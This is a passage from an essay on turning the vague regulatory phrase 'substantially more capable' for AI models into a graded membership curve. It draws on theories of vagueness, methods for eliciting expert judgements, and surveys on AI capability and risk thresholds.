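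Similarity may be closer to how people think. Hampton (2007) argues in *Typicality, Graded Membership and Vagueness* that the central ideas of prototype theory, which explains concepts by their typical examples, can account for people's intuitions about degrees of membership. In the formal version in Lawry's *Vague Concepts and Fuzzy Sets*, a case's degree of membership is its similarity to the nearest clear case. Here the nearest clear case is a gain of 12, and a gain of 9 falls 3 points short. To turn those 3 points into a similarity of 0.7, someone has to decide that similarity falls to zero at a distance of 10, which amounts to deciding that a gain of 2 is clearly not substantial. So the method requires one of the anchors it was supposed to find. Lawry objects more broadly that, for a concept like "tree", similarity seems as hard to define as membership.

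If a degree measures the strength of an expert's judgement, how much the number means depends on the type of scale the experts' answers support. If experts can only rank gains, any relabelling that preserves the order is equally valid. Squaring every degree, for example, would turn 0.7 into 0.49, and a duty with a cut level of 0.5 would start at about 9.1 points instead of 7, although no expert had changed their mind. Exact degrees require experts who can also compare differences, for instance by judging that the step from 4 to 6 points adds as much as the step from 8 to 10. If their comparisons are consistent, setting the two anchors at 0 and 1 determines every degree in between.

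The payoff reading comes from Giles, whose work Lawry summarises. A person who calls a gain substantial promises to pay one unit if the claim is false, and the degree of membership is 1 minus the risk they see in that promise. An expert who wants €30 for risking a €100 penalty therefore puts the degree at 0.7. A company that must declare its model's status to a regulator, and can be fined for a false declaration, is in a similar position. But someone has to rule on whether the claim was false, and in a borderline case the expert may predict the ruling instead of judging the gain.

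### Degree and probability

As in the opening example, the degree of membership of an exactly known gain is not a probability. A gain of 9 points has a degree of 0.7, and more testing can't change that.

Now suppose a developer has withheld its results, and the regulator puts a 70 per cent chance on a gain of 14 points and a 30 per cent chance on a gain of 1. The degree is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, so its expected value is 0.7, the same as the degree for a known gain of 9. But the regulator should order tests here, because they would show which case is true. When the gain is known to be 9, the regulator should apply the duties the rule attaches to 0.7.

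Borderline cases and missing facts can occur together. If a gain is equally likely to be 5 or 9 points, its degree of membership is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.7, and the regulator has to track both the possible degrees and their probabilities. Probability words are vague too, and *Measuring Vague Meanings of Probability Terms* (1986) sets out techniques for measuring what they mean. For example, a 70 per cent chance of rain might count as "likely" to degree 0.9, which measures how well the word fits rather than the chance of rain.

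### The sorites argument

Philosophers test theories of vagueness on the sorites argument, which takes its name from the Greek word for a heap. For capability gains it runs as follows:

1. A gain of 12.0 points is substantial.
2. If a gain of 12.0 points is substantial, so is a gain of 11.9.
3. If a gain of 11.9 points is substantial, so is a gain of 11.8.
4. The same holds for each further step of a tenth of a point, down to: if a gain of 2.1 points is substantial, so is a gain of 2.0.
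5. Therefore, a gain of 2.0 points is substantial.

The starting premise is true, because 12 points is the anchor for "clearly yes". Each of the 100 conditionals is hard to deny, because a tenth of a point seems too little to separate a substantial gain from an insubstantial one. Each step infers q from p and "if p then q". Yet the conclusion is false, because 2 points is the anchor for "clearly not". A shorter version replaces the 100 conditionals with the general premise that any gain a tenth of a point smaller than a substantial gain is itself substantial.

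According to degree theories, the argument fails because it has so many steps. Each conditional is very nearly true, but the small shortfalls add up. The panel illustrates this if each conditional is read as "it is not the case that the larger gain qualifies and the smaller one doesn't". Only the rater whose line is at 12.0 rejects the conditional from 12.0 to 11.9, so it has degree 0.99. Every later conditional also has degree 0.99, because exactly one rater rejects it, a different one each time. The hundred shortfalls of 0.01 add up to 1, which is enough to get from a true premise to a false conclusion.

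Supervaluationism, which Kit Fine developed in a 1975 paper, starts from the idea that a vague word can be made precise in many acceptable ways. A sentence is true if it holds on all of them, false if it holds on none, and otherwise neither. "A gain of 9 points is substantial" is therefore neither true nor false. The general premise of the short argument is false, since every sharp line has a smallest gain that qualifies. Oddly, this makes it true that some tenth of a point makes the difference, though this isn't true of any particular tenth.

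Epistemicism, whose best-known defence is Timothy Williamson's book *Vagueness* (1994), holds that a vague term has one correct boundary and that nobody can know where it is. On this view, one of the 100 conditionals is false. Many people find this hard to believe even of "tall". It is harder still to believe of a phrase like "substantially more capable", which has had little time to acquire a hidden exact meaning.

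A regulator can avoid choosing between these theories. Instead of requiring a sentence to hold on every acceptable line, Iacona and Iaquinto (2025), in *Quantitative supervaluationism*, count the lines on which it holds and weight each by how acceptable it is. For a gain of 9, that gives 0.7. They say the result can measure either how close the sentence is to the truth or how reasonable it is to accept it, and an epistemicist can agree to the second reading. For the epistemicist, 0.7 does express uncertainty, but it is uncertainty about where the line lies, which no test of the model would reduce.

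### Why the minimum rule for "and" fails

In Zadeh's original theory, "p and q" has the lower of the degrees of p and q, "p or q" has the higher, and "not p" has 1 minus the degree of p. Suppose model A has a gain of 7.2 points and model B has a gain of 7.0. On the curve, "A qualifies" then has degree 0.52 and "B qualifies" has degree 0.50. "A does not qualify" therefore has degree 0.48, and so does "B qualifies and A does not", because 0.48 is lower than 0.50.

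That sentence should be plainly false, because A gained more than B and so passes any cutoff that B passes. Williamson made the same objection with the example of a man drifting off to sleep. At some moment "he is awake" and "he is asleep" have the same middling degree, and the minimum rule also gives that degree to "he is awake and he is asleep".

No formula that uses only the two degrees can solve the problem. Multiplying them gives 0.24 instead of 0. Adding them and subtracting 1, with a floor of 0, correctly gives 0 here, but it gives "A qualifies and B qualifies" a degree of 0.02, when 50 of the 100 raters would agree with it. Any such formula must give "B qualifies and B qualifies" the same degree as "B qualifies and B does not", because both combine 0.5 with 0.5, but the first should have degree 0.5 and the second should have degree 0.

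Lawry reports a related proof by Dubois and Prade. If "p or p" must have the same degree as p, the rule for "or" has to be the maximum. If "p or not p" must also always have degree 1, then p or its negation must have degree 1, which leaves no borderline cases.

The payoff reading does offer a rationale for the minimum rule. Giles supposed that whoever asserts "p and q" lets an opponent choose which of the two claims to hold them to. The speaker's risk is then the larger of the two claims' risks, so the degree of "p and q" is the smaller of their degrees. But anyone who asserted "p and not p" on these terms would always lose to an opponent who knew the facts. Giles later concluded that there is "no viable truth-functional representation" of "and" and "or" for fuzzy sentences, meaning no viable rule that works from the degrees of the parts alone.

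Lawry also describes a voting procedure that reproduces the minimum rule. Each voter has a level of scepticism between 0 and 1, and accepts a claim if its degree is at least that level. A voter at level y accepts the negation of a claim if a voter at level 1 − y would reject the claim. If levels are spread evenly, every voter below 0.48 accepts that B qualifies and that A does not, so the proportion accepting both is 0.48. But these voters also accept that A qualifies, which contradicts their other answer, and a regulator would find it hard to defend a figure that depends on them.

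### Degrees that combine as probabilities do

Dorothy Edgington's reply is to keep degrees and change the rule. She calls her degrees "verities", meaning closeness to clear truth, and combines them in the same way as probabilities:

verity of "p and q" = verity of p × verity of q given p

The last term is the degree q would have if one decided to count p as definitely true. If B counts as qualifying, A must qualify too, so the degree of "A does not qualify" drops to 0. "B qualifies and A does not" therefore has verity 0.50 × 0 = 0. "A qualifies and B does not" has verity 0.02, which matches the two raters whose lines lie at 7.1 and 7.2.

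However, the degrees of a clause's parts no longer determine the degree of the whole clause. This does not affect a simple trigger, with one term on one scale, but it matters for a clause such as "substantially more capable in biology and in cyber attack". Suppose 60 of 100 raters say yes to each part, so the model has degree 0.6 for each. If the same 60 raters say yes to both, the combined degree is 0.6. If the 40 who say no on biology all say yes on cyber attack, only 20 say yes to both, and the combined degree is 0.2. With a cut level of 0.5, the duty applies in the first case but not in the second, although the published curves for biology and cyber attack are the same in both cases.

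Another problem concerns the short sorites argument. Every rater draws a line that makes the general premise false at some step, so the premise has verity 0, the lowest possible. Yet most people find it convincing. Edgington regards the long version as basic and holds that the general premise rests on its instances. Keefe (2021), in *Prefaces, Sorites and Guides to Reasoning*, replies that nobody arrives at the premise by checking instances. People accept each instance because they believe that so small a difference can't matter. Keefe's account is the better one as psychology, since Edgington can explain why people accept each step of the long argument but not why they accept the general premise of the short one.

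According to Keefe, people's confidence in a compound sentence can also be a poor guide to whether it is true. So experts may place gains on a scale quite reliably and still give answers about general principles that contradict those placements.

Decock and Douven (2017), in *What Verities May Be*, object that Edgington doesn't explain where verities come from or why they should behave as probabilities. They propose an answer based on how concepts relate in a conceptual space. A regulator with a panel can give a simpler answer, because the degrees are proportions of the panel's lines, and proportions obey the laws of probability.

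### How exact 0.7 can be

A degree of exactly 0.7 may be more precise than the word "substantial" is. If the 100 raters were a random sample of a larger group of experts, the 95 per cent interval around 0.7 would run from about 0.61 to 0.79. On this curve, that range is equivalent to 0.9 points of gain either way, or a little over three weeks of progress at the frontier. A larger panel would narrow the interval.

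Vagueness about the curve itself would remain even with more raters. The curve has corners at exactly 2 and 12 points, but "clearly substantial" has borderline cases of its own, and one could run the sorites argument on it, starting at a gain of 20 points and working down. Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness. It also affects the choice of lines, since experts may be unsure whether a line at 3 points is acceptable. Iacona and Iaquinto let lines be acceptable to different degrees, so a doubtful line could count for less. They concede that this doesn't solve the problem, because the weights are exact numbers too. A regulator can show this vagueness more openly by rounding degrees or publishing a band of curves.

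A regulator also can't remove the vagueness by announcing a number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a speaker can't make "child" literally mean anyone under eighteen just by intending it. Listeners would think the speaker was adapting the word for a special purpose. A published curve is likewise a decision about how to apply the term, based on evidence of how experts use it.

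### The reading a regulator can defend

The strongest candidate for the meaning of a degree is the share of acceptable sharp lines at or below the gain, averaged over the raters. Lawry quotes Peter Walley's requirement that a measure's interpretation be clear enough to guide the people who assess it, serve as a basis for action, and support the rules for combining values. The average share meets this requirement better than the alternatives. Raters know what to report, a developer can recalculate the degree from their answers, and degrees combine by the laws of probability. Unlike a simple poll, it also records individual raters' hesitation. The similarity reading needs an external anchor, the strength-of-judgement reading needs experts who can compare differences reliably, and the payoff reading needs an adjudicator.

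A regulator that adopts this reading has to keep every rater's answers, because it can't evaluate a clause containing "and" from the average curve alone. If the clause involves two scales, the separate ranges for each scale are not enough either, and the regulator must also find out whether raters who are strict about biology are strict about cyber attack. It has to defend its choice of raters too, since a different panel could give a different degree. Each rater also has to accept that a tenth of a point will sometimes decide whether a term applies, which many would deny if asked directly.

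The degree also can't rank gains above the upper anchor, because gains of 13 and 30 points both have degree 1. Williamson objected that theories of this type don't allow Saul to be brave and David to be braver. He assumed that the braver man must be brave to a higher degree. Iacona and Iaquinto reject this assumption, because both men can be brave on every acceptable line even if David is braver. Similarly, a gain of 30 points is far larger than one of 13 but no more clearly substantial. A regulator that wants heavier duties for the larger gain needs another term with its own curve.

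## How to ask experts where a term applies

If a degree is the share of acceptable sharp lines at or below a gain, a regulator can ask each rater where such a line could go. Researchers have also asked about vague words in several other ways, and the same people produce different curves when the form of the question changes.

### Six question formats

The simplest format is a yes-or-no question, such as "Model B scores 8 points more than model A. Is B substantially more capable than A?" The regulator repeats the question for gains of 2, 4, 6 points and so on. The question is easy to answer, but the format doesn't record the hesitation discussed earlier, and one rater's answers can't produce a graded curve.

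In direct rating, experts answer a question such as "On a scale from 0 to 10, how substantial is a gain of 8 points?" A mark of 6 gives a degree of 0.6, and the regulator averages the marks. In the version that Sancho-Royo and Verdegay describe, the rater sees the object itself and only the analyst knows its measured value. The analyst can also ask the reverse question, which gain is substantial to degree 0.5, or ask trained raters to draw the whole curve relating gain to degree.

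A third format asks for the range of values a term fits, with a question such as "From what gain to what gain would you call B substantially more capable?" This suits terms that stop applying at both ends, such as "young" or "moderately more capable". "Substantially" has no upper end, so the rater names only a minimum. That one answer replaces a series of yes-or-no questions, but it is still a sharp cutoff.

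In pairwise comparison, the rater sees two cases and answers a question such as "Which of these gains better deserves the word 'substantial', and by how much?" According to Sancho-Royo and Verdegay, people with no knowledge of fuzzy sets can do this easily, but the number of comparisons grows quickly and the answers can contradict each other. Seven cases make 21 pairs and 14 cases make 91. If raters see only index numbers, choosing is trivial because 9 points is more than 6, and only the answer to "by how much" gives the regulator useful information.

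In the fifth format, raters say where "no" turns into "yes". Cornelissen, van den Berg and colleagues call this transition interval estimation in *Eliciting Expert Knowledge for Fuzzy Evaluation of Agricultural Production Systems* (2002). For capability, the question would be, "Up to what gain is B clearly not substantially more capable, and from what gain is it clearly so?" Each rater's two answers mark the ends of the range of acceptable lines described earlier. For a 9-point gain, a rater who answers 4 and 10 contributes a degree of (9 − 4)/(10 − 4), or 0.83.

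The deck-of-cards method, finally, lets raters express differences with blank cards instead of numbers. Dutta, García-Zamora and colleagues (2025), in *Building Interval Type-2 Fuzzy Membership Function*, set out a version in which an analyst works through the cards with one rater. With invented answers, it would run as follows:

1. The rater lays out gains of 2, 5, 7, 9 and 12 points in order. The first has a degree of practically 0 and the last a degree of 1.
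2. The rater puts blank cards between neighbouring gains, with more cards where the difference in how well "substantial" fits is larger. No card counts as one unit of difference, one card as two units, and so on.
3. Suppose the rater places 1, 2, 2 and 1 cards. The differences are 2, 3, 3 and 2 units, which add up to 10, so the degrees are 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.
4. The analyst shows the rater the ratios between these degrees. For example, the word fits a gain of 9 four times as well as a gain of 5. If the rater disagrees, they change the ratio, and the analyst finds the closest consistent set of degrees, converts it back into cards and asks again.

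A rater who can't decide on a number of cards may give a range. With 2 to 4 cards between 7 and 9 points, a 7-point gain has a degree between 0.42 and 0.50, and a 9-point gain has a degree between 0.80 and 0.83. The lowest and highest values are the edges of a band of curves for that rater.

The feedback in the fourth step is valuable because raters see what their answers imply before the regulator uses them. But the method measures the strength of a judgement, and a rater may have no real view on whether a word fits one case four times as well as another. It also takes an analyst's time for every rater. A regulator that defines degrees as shares of lines could use this method as a check on a few raters, but shouldn't mix the degrees it produces with those based on shares of lines.

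### The same people, two curves

*Interpretation and Estimation of Membership Functions* (Chow, 1993) reports a survey of 13 graduate students in statistics about the term "long line". The students saw printed lines of up to 10 cm. For each line, they said whether it was long and marked the degree to which it counted as long, from 0 to 1.

The yes-or-no curve was much steeper. At 4 cm nobody called the line long, yet the average rating was 0.335. At 5 cm the two methods gave 0.154 and 0.450, at 6 cm they agreed almost exactly, and at 7 cm they gave 0.923 and 0.753. If one joins the results for whole centimetres with straight lines, the two curves reach the cut levels from the opening example at these lengths:

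| Cut level | Yes-or-no answers | Direct ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5.2 cm | 3.0 cm |
| 0.5 | 5.8 cm | 5.3 cm |
| 0.75 | 6.4 cm | 7.0 cm |

The distance between the lowest and highest cut levels is 1.2 cm on one curve and 4 cm on the other. Although the same 13 people supplied both sets of answers, a duty with a cut level of 0.25 would start 2.2 cm earlier under direct rating, a difference of more than a fifth of the scale.

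Chow's results also show why. Eleven of the 13 students said yes exactly when their own rating was at least 0.5, and nobody said yes below that. A poll therefore counts the raters whose own rating is at least 0.5 and discards how far above it they are. Chow treats the difference as a bias in polling and proposes a correction that assumes direct ratings are the truth. If degrees are shares of lines, there is no reason to treat the ratings that way.

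Even with something as familiar as length, people's stated thresholds don't quite match their judgements of particular cases. The survey shows this, though Chow doesn't discuss it. Before the students saw the series of lines, they named the shortest line they would call long. Four said 5 cm, but only two later called a 5 cm line long. Six named a minimum of 6 cm or less, but eight later called a 6 cm line long.

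Repeating cases also changed the answers. Twelve students called a 6.9 cm line "long", but in another series only ten said the same of a 6.94 cm line. The average ratings for those two lines changed less, from 0.759 to 0.717, though averages can hide individual changes that cancel out. The study had 13 volunteers from one department, so these figures are best read as a warning about how large the effects could be for a regulator.

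### Hens, spinners and engineers' questionnaires

Cornelissen and colleagues tested the transition interval on a question closer to regulation. They asked thirteen experts to say in writing how many laying hens per square metre are acceptable, given a hen's need to move. On average, the transition interval was 5.4 hens wide and centred on 8.9, so the degree of acceptability falls from 1 at 6.2 hens to 0 at 11.6. It is about 0.5 at 9 hens, the legal limit for deep-litter and aviary systems in the study, and 0 at the 18 hens of a battery cage.

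The experts disagreed far more than this neat curve suggests. One placed the borderline zone between 1 and 4 hens and another between 20 and 25. The zones ranged from 2 to 14 hens wide. The study also treated the middle of each zone as that expert's sharp line, to imitate a yes-or-no poll. This produced a much wider curve, which the study attributes to the expert who answered 20 to 25. Because the experts were never asked the yes-or-no question separately, the study compares ways of averaging and can't show how they would have answered it.

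They also compared the formats for effort and consistency, using their own judgement rather than measurements. They considered yes-or-no questions and direct ratings time-consuming when there are many cases. They marked only direct rating as inconsistent, because raters struggle to give the same exact number twice. In their view, the transition interval takes little time and allows for hesitation, but experts may find its two boundaries harder to grasp than a plain yes or no.

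This method also needs a numerical scale. The presence or absence of perches has none, so the experts instead gave a range for the degree to which the term applied. The midpoints of these ranges averaged 0.9 with perches and 0.2 without. Of the 13 experts, one didn't answer and one filled in the form incorrectly. A regulator could use this variant for parts of "competently performing" that have no scale, such as whether a model can hold a conversation at all.

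*Membership Functions I* (Chameau and Santamarina, 1987) compared four question formats: point estimation (which Cornelissen and colleagues treat as yes-or-no polling), interval estimation, drawing the membership curve, and pairwise comparison. Twenty-two professors and graduate students filled in the questionnaires, which covered technical and non-technical topics. Some questions used the participants as measuring instruments, and others drew on their knowledge. A panel on AI would do both, since its members would judge the evidence in front of them and draw on what they know about models.

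In the follow-up, *Membership Functions II*, Santamarina and Chameau (1987) found that difficulty, imprecision and the shape of the curve are related, and that fuzziness in a person's understanding always appears in the answer. A wide borderline zone may therefore mean that "substantial" is vague, or that the raters found the cases hard to understand. A regulator can partly separate the two by asking raters how difficult each case was. If the zone narrows once they get better explanations, some of its original width came from the raters' poor understanding of the cases.

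Wallsten, Budescu and colleagues used graded pairwise comparison in their 1986 study of probability words. Participants saw two probabilities as areas on spinners and judged which one a word such as "likely" described better, and by how much. The resulting curves differed widely between people, but the differences were stable. The curves also predicted the participants' answers to a separate task, in which two words competed to describe one probability. Of the three studies, this one gives the best evidence that a membership function can capture something real about how a person uses a word. The study also counts against treating disagreement as noise that a larger sample would remove.

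### What the raters should see

A rater who sees only index numbers may judge the number instead of the improvement, and 10 may seem substantial because it is round. The benchmark conversions described earlier can help. For a reference model at 140 on the index, they look roughly like this:

| Gain | ARC-AGI | WeirdML |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 25% | 39% |
| 4 points | 43% | 47% |
| 8 points | 63% | 55% |
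| 12 points | 79% | 63% |

These are expected scores, and a real model's scores can differ from them. Raters should see more than one benchmark, because the same 8 points look much more impressive on ARC-AGI than on WeirdML.

Pairs of real models give raters more evidence to judge. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5, for example, are 8.2 index points apart. A case file could contain their results on a dozen tests and their attempts at the same few tasks, with the models' names removed. Only the analyst would know the index scores, as in Sancho-Royo and Verdegay's form of direct rating.

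Raters who judge sample work may respond to writing style or a lucky choice of task, and specialists may give too much weight to their own field. Even for "long line", some of Chow's students said they would consider a line's thickness, and for "young" they mentioned dress, career and marital status. The gain for a real pair is also measured with error, so the true gain may differ from 8.2 points, and the error will blur any curve fitted to the answers.

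A regulator therefore does best to use both kinds of material in sequence. Raters first judge anonymous pairs, which gives them an idea of what a gain looks like in practice. They then see the index and name their two anchors. A large mismatch between the two sets of answers would suggest that the raters misunderstood the index or that it misses something they care about.

The wording of the questions needs the same care. Most of Chow's students didn't treat "young" as the opposite of "old", so a regulator can't ask experts which gains are trivial and count the rest as substantial. All the experts also need the same list of labels.

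### What can shift the answers

Psychologists use "anchoring" to mean that people's estimates stay too close to a number they have just seen, which is different from the anchors of a curve. In Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), participants watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median estimate was 25 after the wheel stopped at 10, and 45 after it stopped at 65. An example threshold in a draft rule, such as "8 points", would look far more relevant to a panel than the wheel's number, which participants had no reason to think was informative. The regulator therefore shouldn't circulate example thresholds before the raters have answered.

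The range of cases may similarly affect ratings. After comparing lines of slightly different lengths, Chow suspected that the other lines on the page influenced the ratings. Comparing lines of identical length across two series gives a cleaner test. In one series, lengths ran evenly from 1 to 10 cm, and in the other, nine of the ten lines were at least 8 cm long. The average ratings for lines of 8, 9 and 10 cm were lower in the second series, but only by about 0.02 at most.

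That is only partly reassuring, because the questionnaire told the students that every line was between 0 and 10 cm, whereas gains in capability have no such maximum. A panel that sees gains of up to 30 points may well set its anchors higher than one that sees gains of up to 12. The stated range might also draw answers towards its midpoint. The most common answer for the minimum length of a long line was 5 cm, although the average was 6.4 cm.

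Raters' knowledge of the legal consequence is harder to deal with. Lorkowski and Kreinovich, two computer scientists, use decision theory to analyse direct rating and conclude that the degrees people give combine probability with utility, meaning how good or bad the outcomes are. Their argument is theoretical, but it implies that a rater who knows that 0.5 triggers costly tests may give 0.4 to a model they consider harmless and 0.6 to an equally improved model that worries them.

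Raters still need to know the purpose of the rule, because what counts as substantial in law often depends on it. A gain large enough to justify fresh safety tests may be too small to justify a ban on release, so raters who don't know the purpose are judging a different term. The regulator can tell them that the clause is used to decide when earlier safety findings are out of date, but withhold the cut levels and the triggers. Better still, it can leave the cut levels undecided until the panel has finished. To test whether the consequence still affects answers, it can tell half the panel that the duty is a short notice and the other half that it is a full audit.

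### Choosing the raters

Cornelissen and colleagues complain that studies of this kind seldom justify their choice of experts. They define the field of knowledge, list candidates, and then apply published criteria, which the candidates or their peers can assess. An ethologist helped them find 18 candidates from research institutes, an animal protection society and an agricultural advisory service. The criteria were length of experience, number of relevant projects and involvement in public debate. Five candidates declined because they no longer worked in the field and their knowledge was out of date, which would happen sooner in AI.

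The authors have stakeholders say which issues matter and experts judge what the measurements mean. For an AI rule, companies, users and people exposed to the risks could help decide which capabilities the clause should cover, and the raters would then judge individual gains.

Many of the people who understand the leading models best work for the companies that would have to comply. Cornelissen and colleagues faced a milder form of this problem with farmers, who had daily experience of hens but might not be qualified to judge their welfare. They noted that including farmers could still make the result more credible, and they preferred a mixed group because strict and liberal views can compensate for each other. That only works if the mix is right, because each expert added to one side moves the average.

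In a panel of 20, one biased rater who moves their whole borderline zone from above 9 points to below it raises the degree of a 9-point gain by 0.05. If the pooled curve rises by 0.1 per point, as in the wider example earlier, the trigger moves by about half a point, or two weeks of progress at the frontier. Five raters from one company with the same bias could shift it by more than two months. A regulator should therefore limit the number of raters with the same employer or funder, publish raters' interests, and recalculate the curve leaving out each group in turn to see how much that group affects it.

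### Repeated questions and feedback

Repeating some cases shows how reliable a rater is. The second version of a case needs to appear at a different point in the series, preferably some days later, so that the rater doesn't simply remember the first answer. A change from "borderline" to "clearly yes" is normal near the edge of a vague term, but a change from "clearly not" to "clearly yes" suggests carelessness or a misreading.

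The regulator should not drop every inconsistent rater, because the most consistent ones may be applying a crude rule, such as "anything over 10". It can show a rater the conflicting answers, ask for an explanation, and keep both the answers and the explanation. It should set any grounds for exclusion before it sees the results, because otherwise it could shape the curve by choosing whom to exclude.

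Feedback can also come from the rest of the panel. In the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed, experts answer privately, read an anonymous summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then answer again. For the hen expert who put the borderline zone between 20 and 25 hens, above the density of a battery cage, a second round might have revealed a misunderstanding or an argument that the other 12 experts hadn't considered.

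Seeing a summary of the group's answers can anchor raters. If they move towards the median without new reasons, the second round will understate their disagreement, and the curve will look more certain than it should. Raters should read the reasons before they see any figures, and the regulator should publish the curves from both rounds.

### A protocol a regulator could run

The following procedure is for "substantially more capable". The numbers are suggestions, which a pilot with a few raters should test.

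1. Write down the reference model, the dated edition of the index and the purpose of the clause, and state whether "more capable" means capability in general or in one field.
2. Recruit 30 raters by published criteria, with no more than three from any one employer. Publish their interests.
3. Prepare 12 pairs of models with gains from about 0 to 20 points. Include two pairs with similar gains but different starting levels, to test whether a point means the same along the scale. Remove model names and index scores.
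4. Let the raters practise on a neutral term such as "long line", with an analyst present to answer questions.
5. Show the pairs in random order. For each, ask whether the second model is clearly not, borderline or clearly substantially more capable, and how hard the case was to judge.
6. A week later, repeat three of the pairs. Then explain the index with a conversion table and ask: "Up to what gain is the answer clearly no, and from what gain is it clearly yes?"
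7. Compare each rater's two anchors with their verdicts on the pairs, and ask them to explain any conflict.
8. Circulate anonymous reasons, then the anonymous anchors, and let raters revise their answers with a written explanation.

Thirty raters won't give a very precise curve. In the earlier example with 100 raters, the 95 per cent interval around a degree of 0.7 ran from about 0.61 to 0.79. It widens to about 0.54 to 0.86 with 30 raters and to about 0.45 to 0.95 with 13, the size of the hen panel. Comparisons between halves of the 30-rater panel will therefore detect only large effects.

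The record for each rater should contain the case files, every answer from both rounds, the reasons for any changes and the declared interests. In an invented example, rater 17 first gives anchors of 4 and 10 points, despite having called a pair with a gain of 11 borderline. After looking at that pair again, the rater changes the anchors to 6 and 12, which lowers the rater's contribution to the degree of a 9-point gain from 0.83 to 0.50. A developer who challenges the curve can use the record to see when and why the rater changed the anchors.

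The case files also keep the panel's work usable when Epoch refits its scale. An anchor of "6 points" may then no longer mean the same thing, but a verdict on two particular models still stands. The regulator can look up each pair's new scores and check whether the old curve still fits the verdicts before it calls the panel back.

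## What experts on AI have been asked so far

The protocol above asks experts where a word begins to apply. Researchers have so far asked AI experts whether they agree with general statements about thresholds, and how likely harm would be if a model could do a given task. These studies give an idea of how many experts would take part in a panel and how far apart their answers might be, but they don't produce a membership function.

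### A survey about thresholds

Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, asked experts how far they agreed with 98 statements. They invited 379 people, 268 from an informal network of policy experts run by the OECD and 111 AI researchers from outside it. Of those invited, 166 (44 per cent) took part between mid-September and mid-October 2024. All the questions were optional, and the number of answers per statement fell from about 160 at the start of the questionnaire to about 113 at the end.

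Participants rated each statement from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). These statements, in shortened form, had the highest and lowest averages:

| Statement | Average |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify whether a system exceeds a threshold | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| If a system exceeds a risk threshold, its developer should examine it further before deployment | 1.49 |
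| Thresholds should be future-proof, with periodic updates | 1.47 |
| Governments should be able to enforce thresholds | 1.46 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| There should be a single training compute threshold | −0.53 |
| There should be a single risk threshold for unacceptable risks | −0.67 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds now, and governments later | −1.03 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

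The experts disagreed most about whether some thresholds should use training compute (average score 0.28). They broadly agreed that compute alone shouldn't be used to decide whether a system poses unacceptable risks (1.20), but were less sure that it should be used to pick out systems for closer examination (0.68). On that last statement, participants from private companies averaged −0.17 and everyone else averaged 0.79.

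The experts were also unsure how many thresholds there should be. The five statements with the most "I don't know" answers all concerned the number of compute or risk thresholds. The average score was 0.02 for exactly two tiers of risk threshold and 0.50 for more than two. Support was clearer for several tiers of capability threshold, at 0.90, which is mildly encouraging for a rule that attaches different duties to different degrees of capability.

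Schuett and colleagues define a risk threshold by the probability and severity of harm. They define a capability threshold by both a model's capabilities and the safeguards that would be adequate for them, but they note that others use the term for capability alone. A trigger on Epoch's index is a capability threshold in that narrower sense. Some organisations use "risk threshold" and "capability threshold" interchangeably, which makes it hard to compare their policies.

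### Why agreement doesn't locate a threshold

Suppose two experts strongly agree that there should be several tiers of capability threshold, but one would start the first duty at a gain of 4 points on Epoch's index and the other at 12. Both would answer 2, and a regulator couldn't tell from their answers where to put the first trigger. None of the 98 statements includes a capability level or a benchmark score, so no analysis of the answers could produce one.

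An average of 0.90 measures how strongly people support a principle, so it also isn't a degree of membership, though it looks like one. Nor did the experts strongly prefer numbers. The statement that thresholds should be numbers or ranges of numbers averaged 0.62, and 32 per cent of answers to it were neutral, the highest share in the survey.

The survey is still useful for designing a rule. Experts wanted thresholds to allow for uncertainty (1.38) and to rest on explicit arguments (1.42), and a published curve with each rater's reasons could meet both demands. This support needs some caution, because the paper acknowledges that a long list of statements about thresholds may have suggested to participants that thresholds are desirable.

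### From benchmark tasks to the chance of harm

SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, has asked experts for numerical estimates. Its pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), described a cybercrime group that tries to break into a large American company. The experts estimated the probability that the group would succeed in creating malware with the help of a language model. They were told that the probability without such help was 25 per cent, a figure from professional forecasters.

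The researchers represented the model's capability by the hardest task it could solve on Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking puzzles. Cybench lists how long the fastest human team took on each puzzle, and the researchers chose five with times ranging from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each puzzle, the experts had seven and a half minutes to read it and make an estimate, five minutes to discuss the estimate in their group, and two and a half minutes to revise it.

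Twenty experts received invitations and eleven accepted, but only seven gave usable time to the whole exercise, and the researchers excluded two of those for misreading the question. The published table contains final answers from seven people on the two easiest puzzles and five on the others. Their averages, by discussion group, are as follows:

| Fastest human time on the hardest puzzle the model can solve | Group A | Group B |
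|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 27% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 72% | 38% |

The two groups' answers began almost level and ended 34 points apart. If a duty applied once the probability of success reached 50 per cent, a figure invented for this example, Group A's answers would trigger it at the four-hour puzzle, while Group B's would never trigger it.

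Both groups had read the same descriptions of the puzzles, and they disagreed mainly about how much a model that could solve them would help criminals. Group A thought that a model able to solve hard puzzles would help a lot, because many criminals lack technical skill. Group B thought that real malware development is messier than a self-contained puzzle, and that few criminals know how to use a model well. Members of each group ended up with similar estimates (both remaining members of Group B gave 38 per cent for the hardest puzzle), so a regulator who consulted only one group would have seen little sign of the disagreement.

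The experts also asked whether the model could solve a puzzle every time or just once, and what defences the company had. SaferAI's later guide, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), settles the first point by specifying that a model can solve a task if it succeeds more than nine times out of ten, and that it mostly fails on anything harder.

### A larger study, with simulated raters

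In December 2025, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, extended the method to nine kinds of cyber attack. They estimate yearly damage by multiplying four factors:

yearly damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per successful attack

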